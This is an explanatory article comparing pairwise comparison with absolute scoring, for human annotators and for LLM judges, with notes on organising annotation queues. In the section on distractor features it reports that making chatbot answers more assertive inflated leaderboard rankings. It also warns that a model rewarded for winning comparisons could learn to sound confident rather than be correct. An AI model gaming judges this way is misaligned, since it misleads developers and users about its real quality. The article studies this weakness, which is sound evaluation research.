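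The average W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 when they compared and 0.62 when they rated. Experts agreed more when they compared in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The gap was generally larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception than for coloration.

For each quality, each expert gave 50 scores when rating and 612 verdicts when comparing, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. To allow for this difference, Zhao and colleagues used each expert's ratings to work out which painting the expert favoured in each of the same 612 pairs. Agreement on individual pairs was still higher for the direct comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.373 against 0.306. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42%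 of pairs when comparing and on 29% when the verdicts came from their ratings.

This check shows that a direct verdict is somewhat more reliable than one worked out from two ratings, but it does not control for effort. The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took about 7. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ratings of three experts would have a reliability of about 0.83, compared with 0.74 for one expert's comparisons. The ratings would take the three experts about an hour and a half in total, while the comparisons would take the one expert more than seven hours.

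The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. On Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings, comparisons scored only slightly higher than ratings (0.552 versus 0.532). The two measures may give different results because of ties, since an expert who gives 50 paintings only five different scores ranks many of them equally. The order of the tasks could also have helped the comparisons, because the experts had already studied every painting before comparing them.

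The experts were at least fairly consistent with themselves. When Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the pairs, each expert gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time. The experts also rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. These results are far better than those Graham and colleagues described for translation, though the tasks differ in many ways. An expert needed less than half a minute for a typical pair of paintings. Long texts are harder to compare, so the gain may not carry over to chatbot answers.

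Ratings were still useful because comparisons alone could not show where a painting stood on the scale from 1 to 5. For each combination of type and quality, Zhao and colleagues chose up to six paintings on whose ratings the experts had closely agreed. They used these paintings as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the rest. They tried this with two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores. With the fixed points, the two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without them, the methods ordered the paintings almost identically, but their scores differed by 0.28 points.

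The raw ratings also show why a shared scale is hard to achieve. All the experts had studied reference paintings for each score beforehand and could look at them again at any time. Even so, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% among the experts. Some of this variation may reflect the paintings, since each panel saw a different set.

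### Answers from chatbots

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers to questions in ten Indian languages, found a smaller advantage for pairwise comparison than the paintings study did. Three annotators compared each of 21,690 pairs of answers from 30 models, and three scored each of 2,880 single answers on its language, its quality and whether it contained made-up claims. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 for the comparisons and 0.49 for the scores. The gap was wider for questions about health and finance (0.57 against 0.49) than for questions about local culture (0.50 against 0.47).

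Most annotators found comparing answers easier and quicker than scoring them. One reason is that they could choose an answer without assessing every aspect of it, whereas scoring required them to search the web to check for made-up claims. The difference in kappa may therefore come partly from the questions annotators were asked, rather than from the presence of a second answer.

In pairs where human scorers had found made-up claims in both answers, people who compared the answers still named a winner 53% of the time. A developer who saw only these verdicts would not learn that both answers were unreliable.

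### When ratings and choices disagree

Higher agreement would be less useful if choosing between responses measured something different from scoring them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two methods favour the same responses, using 500 pairs from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better response in each pair or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each item and compared the results of the two methods.

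The ratings and choices matched on only 40.6% of pairs. On 45%, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. On 14.2%, the two methods gave opposite winners.

Ordinary disagreement between workers could account for much of the mismatch between ratings and choices, from which Bansal and colleagues conclude that people perceive quality differently under the two methods. The researchers also compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit if only one side had said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the ratings and choices gives nearly the same figure, 63.1%. The method may still have had some effect, because the combined answers of three people should be steadier than those of one person.

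Bansal and colleagues give an example in which the method of collecting judgements does seem to have mattered. The workers who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately penalised the denser one for not following the instructions. It is unclear how common this is. The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, in which people rate dense responses higher but prefer accuracy when they choose between responses.

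Whether annotators rate responses separately or choose between them could also change the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from an LLM judge to build two improved versions of Alpaca, one from ratings and one from choices. Human annotators then judged both versions and the original against an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions. When the annotators chose between responses, the version built from choices had a win rate of 45.1%, the version built from ratings 39.2% and the original 33.9%. When they rated responses separately, the two versions improved on the original by nearly the same amount (4.3 and 5.0 points). Annotators comparing responses may have noticed a real difference that they missed when rating, or they may have favored a trait that matters only when people see two responses together. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

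A similar conflict appeared when TREC, a long-standing series of evaluations of search technology, ran a contest for AI research agents, which search for documents and write a report from them. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes how two of the agents performed. In one batch of topics, human assessors clearly preferred the agent whose reports covered fewer of the required points. In another batch, the assessors listed key facts from the source documents before comparing the reports. They leaned towards the agent with better coverage in the earlier batch, although the difference was not statistically significant. Listing the facts may have made the assessors pay more attention to completeness, but the topics had also changed. Coverage is also a narrower measure than an overall human score, so the conflict does not show that people would have rated the agents differently from how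 they compared them.

### The size of the advantage

In these experiments, choosing the better output raised chance-corrected agreement by 0.005 to 0.07, with the smallest gains for translations and the largest for paintings. Marking errors side by side raised it by 0.03 in one language pair and by 0.12 in the other. If annotators use two possible verdicts equally often, a rise of 0.07 means three or four more agreements in every 100 pairs of outputs, and a rise of 0.12 means six.

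For text, the advantage of simply choosing the better output is mainly speed, and it is greatest when there are only two systems and the outputs are short. Annotators who mark errors with both outputs in view take about three times as long, but they may agree more and are much more consistent about errors the outputs share.

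## Whether language-model judges also do better with pairs

Many researchers assume that pairwise comparison suits LLM judges as well as it suits people. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe comparisons as more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgements, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. Their own experiments do not test this claim, because every judge in them compared pairs.

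Several of the reasons for asking human annotators to compare outputs do not carry over to LLM judges. An LLM judge that scores every output with the same prompt applies the same general leniency to all of them, which cancels out when the scores are compared, and it does not get tired. Comparison does not save reading either, because comparing every pair among several outputs means processing each output more than once. Comparison still has two possible advantages. It may avoid the ties that a coarse scale produces, and a second output may help the judge notice real differences. The evidence for the first advantage is strong. The second output often helps too, but it also makes some judges easier to mislead.

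### How many levels a scale really has

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges assess the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, usually about four per prompt, in five formats. Three formats were absolute: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. In the fourth, the judge compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the fifth, a tournament, the judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt. The researchers then checked how often each format picked the response that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had scored highest. Random choice would have picked that response 36% of the time.

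| Format | Chance that two responses tie | Prompts with a tie for first place | Picks GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Comparison with a fixed response | 26–37% | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The ranges cover three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often responses tied, and the choice of judge for 0.4%. This is partly unavoidable, since a judge with only two possible answers must produce ties at least half the time.

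On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores and mostly gave multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues used the chance of a tie to estimate how many levels the scale effectively had. If a judge used k levels equally often, two randomly chosen responses would tie with probability 1/k. DeepSeek's scores out of 100 tied 14.3% of the time, which is equivalent to 1/0.143 = 7 equally used levels. Across the three judges and two ways of doing the calculation, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels, and the 1–5 scale to 3.3 to 4.4. The 0–100 scale was therefore only two to three times as fine, although it has about twenty times as many scores. These figures apply to judges that give their single most likely answer. Averaging several runs, or weighting each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it, gives finer results.

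Some statistics understate the effect of ties. Suppose the correct order of three responses is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. The tau-b version of Kendall's tau gives this judge 0.82 out of 1 because its formula adjusts for ties. Yet anyone who used the judge to choose one response would pick a only half the time. Accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the three judges by tau-b, but the worst for two of the three by tau-a, which does not adjust for ties.

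The tournament had the fewest ties, but with every judge it picked GPT-4's favourite less often than the 0–100 scale did. This is weak evidence against pairwise comparison. The reference was GPT-4's scores rather than human judgments, and other models' scores may resemble GPT-4's simply because both come from scoring. The tournament also always showed the earlier-listed response first, so position bias explains at least part of its poor result. The choice of format also mattered little when Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the responses that DeepSeek had rated highest. Several formats beat random selection, but no format reliably beat another.

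### What comparison recovers

When a judge gives two responses the same score, it may be unable to distinguish them, or its scores may be too coarse to show the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* offers some of the best recent evidence for the second explanation. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs, it nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks matched the labels.

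The study also measured how much a user would gain by following the judge's choices:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0% is no better than choosing at random, and 100% means always choosing the best response available. Ties lower recovery because the user has to break them at random. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the user can expect a quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90. On the 7,000 pairs, recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with comparisons. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. When the scores differed, they matched the labels 75.2% of the time, not far below the 81.1% for comparisons that produced a winner. The labels came with the dataset, and the study treats them as an imperfect stand-in for true quality.

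Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, found a similar advantage for comparison on pairs with a known right answer. They tested whether judges can tell when a chatbot appropriately uses what it knows about a user. In one example, a user who had insisted on meeting online later says that a mix of online and in-person meetings would be better. A good response follows the new preference, and a bad one still follows the old. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 403 such scenarios, each with a good and a bad response, and tested five recent models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the judges compared the two responses, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the good one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, and the two tied in 35.9%.

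Those two figures leave about 1% of pairs in which the scores favoured the bad response, whereas pairwise comparison failed to pick the good response in about one pair in nine. But the scores often tied, and if a user broke the ties by tossing a coin, scoring would be right about 81% of the time. A user who could pass the ties to a person might reasonably prefer scoring.

Liu and colleagues also warn that success with pairs does not show that a judge can assess a single response. A judge that sees both responses can find the mistake by comparing them, but a deployed chatbot usually produces one response, with no corrected version to compare it with.

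The size of the advantage varies widely between studies. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, graded essays. Its agreement with the correct grades was 0.633 when it compared essays and 0.021 when it scored them, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. But 0.021 is barely better than chance, so the comparison is with a scoring method that did not work at all.

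Newer and larger models seem to gain much less from comparison. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could order 4,897 records that people had rated. Comparison improved agreement with the human ratings by 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points in ten of twelve results and made no real difference in the other two.

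### Distractor features

In *PersEvalBench*, the good and bad responses were similar in style and level of detail, so little distracted a judge from the mistake. Real outputs differ in many ways that should not affect the verdict. A distractor feature is a trait that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but sways the verdict anyway, such as a confident tone when the judge is asked which response follows the formatting instructions.

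Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether distractor features affect comparisons more than scores. Let y be a response to a prompt x, and y_f the same response with a feature f added. If f is irrelevant to the criterion p, a judge's assessment R should not change:

R(y | x, p) = R(y_f | x, p)

Tripathi and colleagues say that differences between the two responses distract a judge. They had a language model rewrite responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told it to change only the tone and leave any factual errors in place. The judges were four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and combined the results to reduce position bias.

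One experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs or to include certain keywords. The researchers paired responses that had obeyed all three instructions and differed only in tone, and told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs when they scored each response separately, but declared a tie only 2–7% of the time when they compared the two directly.

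A judge that scored every response 6 would pass this test, because it would always produce a tie. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also used pairs in which one response broke one, two or three of the instructions. Both scoring and comparison could identify the response that followed the instructions, especially when the other broke several. But when the researchers made the worse response more assertive, the larger judges' comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it had broken only one or two instructions. The accuracy of their scores hardly changed, so for this criterion, at least, the scores reflected real differences rather than assertiveness.

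The study's best-known figures come from pairs of ordinary chatbot answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer each judge preferred, rewrote only the losing answer to add a distractor feature, and had the judges evaluate the pair again. The preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. All three distractor features had nearly the same effect, and the larger models were no more resistant overall than the small ones.

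These answers had no answer key, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake. A rewrite that makes a reply clearer or more polite may improve it for a reader. The 35% figure shows how easily the verdict changes, but the evidence that such changes can be errors comes from the formatting experiments.

Exploiting this weakness could raise a model's position on a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, those three rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

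All four judges date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so the results may overstate the problem for current judges. Tripathi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's models because they had used some of those models to write or edit the responses.

### Trick questions and stronger judges

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested OpenAI models as judges on easy pairs and deliberately misleading ones. The easy pairs were 358 pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was clearly preferred. The misleading pairs came from a set of 319 in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. The table shows how often the judges picked the right response. Its middle column gives the results for PrePair, the paper's mixed method.

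| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, PrePair | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Every judge did better on ordinary pairs when it compared the two responses, and better on misleading pairs when it scored them separately. Ties are unlikely to explain the result for ordinary pairs, because the researchers weighted each possible score by its probability, which produced very fine-grained scores. Seeing the other response therefore seems to have helped the judges in itself. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared misleading pairs.

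The choice of method mattered less for the stronger judges. On misleading pairs, scoring was 16 percentage points better than comparing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 2 points better for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, the advantage of comparing fell from 12 points to 4. If this trend has continued, today's best models may be much less easily distracted than those Tripathi and colleagues tested. But four old models from one company are weak evidence for that prediction.

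Jeong and colleagues also looked at why comparisons fail. They had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described the worse response's flaws but chose it anyway.

PrePair is meant to prevent this. The judge first writes an analysis of each response without seeing the other, then compares the responses using both analyses. It gives no scores. In one case, the prompt asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response listed many uses of AI, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 Turbo explained its choice with both responses in view, it preferred the list because it covered more. When it analysed the list separately, its analysis included the point that the prompt had asked for a single example, and it then chose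 the vacuum cleaner.

Analyzing the responses separately matters more than writing an analysis. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an analysis of each response in the same format but with both responses in view, its accuracy on misleading pairs was 38%, compared with 54% for PrePair. PrePair requires an extra model call for each response, although a developer can store an analysis and reuse it in later comparisons. On MT-Bench, PrePair was up to 3 points less accurate than plain comparison for two of the four OpenAI judges and about as accurate for the other two.

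### Asking the same judge again

An LLM judge can change its mind when nothing else has changed. A re-run flip is a case in which the verdict changes when the identical comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, and score each response 50 times. The flip rate for a question is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

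flip rate = 1 − (number of times the most common verdict occurred / number of runs)

A judge that prefers one response in 43 of 50 runs and the other in 7 has a flip rate of 14%, close to this study's average of 13.6%. Yagubyan varied the order of the responses at random between runs, so the average includes changes caused by position bias as well as changes that would occur with the order fixed. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Coding, writing and reasoning questions had some of the highest rates.

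Yagubyan does not report a flip rate for scores, but it can be roughly estimated from their noise. A repeated score typically varied by 0.6 points on the 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. By Thurstone's formula, one new score for each response would reverse their usual order about 41% of the time with a gap of 0.19, and 34% with a gap of 0.36. Rounding would turn many of these reversals into ties, and the gap varied between questions, but the comparisons still appear to have been much steadier than the scores.

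Yagubyan concludes, less favourably, that comparison leads judges to report differences that do not exist. The judges kept picking winners although their average scores for the two sets of responses did not differ significantly. Another explanation is that the scores were too close to the top of the scale to show a difference, since the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that reliably picks the same response may be detecting a real difference that the scores could not show, or it may be responding to a distractor feature. Yagubyan collected no human verdicts on these responses, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

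Developers can make a judge's verdict less likely to flip between runs by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This lowered the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. They can also repeat a comparison and take the majority verdict. At the normal temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Repetition does not remove the effect of prompt wording, since rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

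Verdicts on different pairs can conflict as well. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare three responses in pairs. The smaller model preferred a to b and b to c, but not a to c, in 10.8% of cases, and the larger did so in 7.6%. Qian and colleagues found such cycles in the verdicts of small open models too. Their method of combining several judges gives less weight to judges whose verdicts form more cycles.

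### Better order or better placement

Comparison can seem to improve a judge's decisions without improving its ability to tell good from bad. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested this on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-4o mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers, scored each paper from 1 to 10, and made 1,160 comparisons between them. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into ratings with Elo, a chess rating system in which beating a higher-rated opponent raises a player's rating more, and then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 10.

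Direct scoring and Elo ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with human reviewers' scores were 0.422 and 0.410, a difference well within the margin of error. But with a pass mark of 6, Elo rejected 66.4% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while direct scoring rejected only 4.3%. Direct scoring rejected so few because GPT-4o mini gave 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8.

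Changing the pass mark solves this problem without any comparisons. Huang and Zhou repeated the experiment on all 11,513 papers that had human scores and set each method's pass mark to reject 59.5% of them, the same share as under the human reviewers' scores. Agreement with the reviewers' decisions, measured by kappa, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for direct scoring but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo. Direct scoring now did better, with 24% as many calls to the model. The earlier advantage of comparison came from where the scores fell on the scale, partly because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings, and not from a better ordering of the papers.

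Averaging repeated scores also worked better than comparing pairs for the same number of model calls. The comparisons came to five calls per paper across the 232 papers. When Huang and Zhou instead scored each paper five times and averaged the results, the correlation with the human reviewers was 0.482, against 0.410 for Elo. A statistical model fitted to all the comparisons at once might have done better than Elo, which updates the ratings one comparison at a time.

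On the full set of papers, GPT-4o mini was still less accurate with either method than rejecting every paper would have been, and reading only abstracts limits what any judge can do. The ranking of the methods also changed with the judge. Of the five methods Huang and Zhou tried, direct scoring had the highest correlation for GPT-4o mini, another kind of tournament did best for Llama 3.3 70B, and scoring five papers at once did best for gpt-oss-120b.

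### Choosing a method for an LLM judge

Comparison suits an LLM judge when it is choosing between two outputs of similar quality and style. Separate scores will often tie in such cases, even though the judge may well be able to tell the outputs apart. Comparison is also reasonable when the criterion is overall preference, because the judge should then consider tone and style.

The case for comparing pairs is weaker when there are more than two outputs. In a small test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-4.1 mini chose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts. Recovery was 26.2% when it scored each response and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs, which used more than twice as much text. GPT-5 also did better with scores on 40 prompts, at 79.8% against 68.6%. But in a larger test in the same study, on 3,741 prompts, GPT-5 did better with comparisons,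 at 51.3% against 20.7%, even though almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Because these results are inconsistent, a developer choosing among several outputs should try both methods on a sample with trusted labels.

Scoring is safer when the judge can check a criterion in one output, such as whether a response obeyed its instructions. It also suits decisions that need a pass mark, provided someone sets the mark using examples of known quality. The risk from distractor features is greatest when the makers of the outputs stand to gain from the verdicts. This applies to public leaderboards and to training, where a model rewarded for winning comparisons could learn to sound confident instead of being right.

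Developers who use scores should avoid accept-or-reject judgements if they need to rank the outputs, and should average several runs. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five GPT-5 scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging can break a tie in favour of the wrong response.

A judge can also score every output first and then compare only those that tie. This needs far fewer comparisons, and on the pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, its comparisons were right much more often than chance. The drawback is that some outputs tie because they are equally good. On such pairs, the judges that Tripathi and colleagues used nearly always named a winner, although they were allowed to declare a tie and instructed to be as objective as possible.

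## How a human pairwise annotation queue is organised

Human annotators are somewhat more consistent when they choose between two outputs than when they score them, and much faster when the texts are short. A poorly organised queue can cancel both gains. If the software pairs answers to different questions, or always puts the new system's output on the right, even careful annotators will produce misleading judgements.

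A pairwise annotation queue is a managed list of output pairs awaiting human verdicts, with instructions, criteria and rules for when a pair is complete. Some tools have annotation queues but no pairwise ones. For instance, Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* covers only queues in which people score single items. LangSmith has both kinds. LangChain's *Pairwise annotation queues for comparing agent outputs*, which announced the pairwise kind, recommends it for experiments where it is easier to say which output is better than to explain why.

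### From two experiments to a completed pair

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new prompt improves its customer-service chatbot. It runs the old and new versions on the same 200 saved questions, and LangSmith stores each version's answers as an "experiment". LangChain's *Use annotation queues* describes the next steps. A developer selects the two experiments and clicks a button that is enabled only when exactly two are selected. The developer then names the queue, writes the instructions, lists the criteria and chooses who will judge the pairs. LangSmith pairs the answers and adds them to the queue as soon as the developer submits the form.

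A criterion needs only a short name, such as "accuracy", but the developer should usually add a description. One annotator may take "accuracy" to mean agreement with the company's refund policy, and another may take it to mean that the answer contains no false statements. Developers who define a queue in code should check which criteria annotators can skip, because a criterion is optional unless the developer marks it as required, according to LangChain's *Manage feedback & annotation queues programmatically*. If annotators skip a criterion mostly on difficult pairs, the remaining verdicts will make the comparison look easier than it was.

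In LangSmith, the annotator, called a reviewer, sees Run A on the left and Run B on the right. For each criterion, the annotator chooses "A is better", "B is better" or "Equal", either by clicking or by pressing the A, B or E key. The annotator then presses Done to move to the next pair.

When several people work through the queue at once, LangSmith can reserve a pair for whoever opens it, so that two people don't judge it at the same time. Others can still view the pair but cannot add verdicts or notes. If the annotator leaves without pressing Done, the reservation expires after a period set by the developer, and the pair returns to the queue. A longer period delays the return of abandoned pairs but makes it less likely that a second person will start on a pair while the first is still reading it.

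A pair is complete when enough annotators have pressed Done. The developer can require a set number of annotators, every member of the workspace, or particular people. If the developer names particular people, all of them must finish. Others in the workspace can still judge the pair, but their reviews do not count towards completion. If the developer adds someone to the list partway through, pairs that were already complete stay complete, so earlier pairs may reflect different people's judgement from later ones.

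An annotator who is unsure can requeue a pair. This moves it to the end of that annotator's queue and releases the reservation, without changing the order for anyone else.

Annotators cannot see one another's verdicts, but they can see one another's comments. If the first annotator writes that answer B invents a refund policy, the second may look for the invented policy and choose A. That verdict may well be right, but it is no longer independent, and it will inflate the measured agreement between the two annotators. A team that plans to measure agreement could ask annotators to comment only on technical problems, such as an answer that did not load, and to save remarks about quality until the pair is complete.

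### Twenty hours for 200 questions

If three annotators judge each of the 200 pairs, the queue contains 600 reviews. With two criteria, such as accuracy and tone, annotators give 1,200 verdicts. At two minutes a review, the work takes 20 hours, or 6 hours and 40 minutes per person if the same three people judge every pair.

A second criterion doubles the number of verdicts but not the time, since the annotator reads the answers only once. However, the verdicts are not independent. An annotator who likes an answer's tone may be more inclined to call it accurate, and three people who judge the same pair are reacting to the same two answers. For predicting which version will do better on new questions, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the 200 pairs than to the 1,200 verdicts.

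Small queues can easily give inconclusive results. In a tutorial for the annotation tool Label Studio, people compare two models' answers to 20 questions about the science in films. One model won ten, the other won six, and four were ties. Excluding ties, the first model's win rate was 62.5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% to 85%. The tutorial's code also keeps only the latest annotation of each question, so a team that copied it and assigned three annotators to each question would lose two-thirds of its annotations.

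### Pairing answers to the same question

LangSmith pairs the runs of the two experiments in chronological order, which works if both experiments contain the same questions in the same order. If the new chatbot crashed on question 2 and left no run for it, strict chronological pairing would match the old answer to question 2 with the new answer to question 3, and every later pair would be off by one too. A system that answers several questions at once can also finish them in a different order each time. LangChain does not describe any check that the two runs in a pair answered the same question, so it would be sensible to open a few pairs from the beginning, middle and end of a new queue before annotation starts.

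AG2, an open-source framework for building AI agents, avoids this problem by giving each task an identifier. According to AG2's *Pairwise*, the framework's evaluation function uses that identifier to match the two sets of answers. A missing answer then affects only its own task.

### Hiding which system wrote which answer

Annotators who know which answer comes from the new system may favour it because they expect it to be better, or because a colleague built it. Label Studio's tutorial displays "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" above the left-hand answer and "GPT-5" above the right-hand one for all 20 questions, so a verdict could reflect the annotator's opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI.

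If each system stays on the same side, an annotator may work out after a few pairs that the chattier one is always on the left, even when the names are hidden. Annotators may also slightly favour one side, whichever system is on it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of human judgements for training reward models, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether annotators favoured the response they read later or whether stronger models had supplied more of the second responses.

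If the whole difference came from the annotators, they picked the second response in about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. If each system always appeared on the same side, this preference would make two equally good systems appear to have win rates of 47% and 53%, and collecting more verdicts would only make the false difference look more certain. Randomising the sides would make the preference help each system about equally often.

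LangChain's instructions for LangSmith's pairwise queues do not mention shuffling the sides on which outputs appear. Annotators can also open a detailed record of each run, which may reveal the model or prompt behind it. A team that needs a blind comparison should test what its annotators can see, and could mix the two systems' outputs at random before loading them, keeping a private list of which system produced each output.

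AG2 has built-in blinding. For a large evaluation, it exports a file with one line for each combination of task and criterion. Each line contains the question and two answers, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, in random order. Annotators add "1", "2" or "tie". A field called "first_variant" records which system wrote Response 1, so that the software can map the verdicts back to the systems. Because this field is on the same line as the answers, emailing annotators the raw file would undo the blinding, and AG2 warns developers to keep the field hidden from them.

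Researchers can do the same with a spreadsheet. The annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) judged 450 pairs across three files, with the labels A and B randomised separately for every row so that recognising a system's style in one row would not reveal its label in the next. They were also instructed to ignore asterisks and other formatting symbols in the spreadsheet, since these would not be visible in a finished chatbot answer.

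Other information can also influence a verdict. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had three annotators rate 50 pairs of texts, with the two texts in each pair shown in random order. The researchers hid the model's name, how it had received its instructions, any automated scores and the other annotators' judgements. Hiding automated scores is useful if the team later wants to use the human verdicts to test an LLM judge, because annotators who have seen the judge's score may repeat it.

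Blinding does not always hide a model's identity, because some models have a recognisable style and some mention their own name. Removing such a style would change what the annotators are supposed to judge.

### Buttons, sliders and criteria

The developer also has to decide which verdicts annotators can give. *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, a guide to the open-source annotation tool Potato, describes two main designs. In the first, the annotator clicks on the better output, and the developer can add a "No preference" button. In the second, the annotator moves a slider, for example from −3 ("A is much better") through 0 ("Equal") to 3 ("B is much better").

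A tie button lets annotators record that two outputs are equally good, but it also lets them avoid difficult decisions. Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2 for that reason. Their annotators had to say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, unless both were so bad that choosing was pointless. Ties still occurred in 22% of cases, because annotators contradicted one another and their average rounded to zero. Forcing a choice also revealed some differences that were not visible in the scores. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

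Without a tie button, an annotator who sees no difference has to guess. Random guesses add noise without favouring either system, but the guesses may instead depend on length or position. Even a developer who only wants to choose between two versions may need to know if most answers are equally good, because the cheaper version would then be the obvious choice.

A slider records how much better one output is, which a simple choice does not. But people use the scale differently, which is also a problem with absolute scoring. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger collection, used the same options with annotators from two contractors. One contractor's annotators mostly chose "better" for one side or the other, while the other's mostly chose options near the middle. The researchers suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give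 firmer judgements, although the two groups also worked on different kinds of prompts.

A finer rating scale does not necessarily change how models rank. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lets its annotators rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or choose a tie. In *Command A* (2025), its report on a model of that name, Cohere found that win rates calculated from all five options ranked models in the same order as win rates calculated from only wins, losses and ties. It kept the five options because they helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

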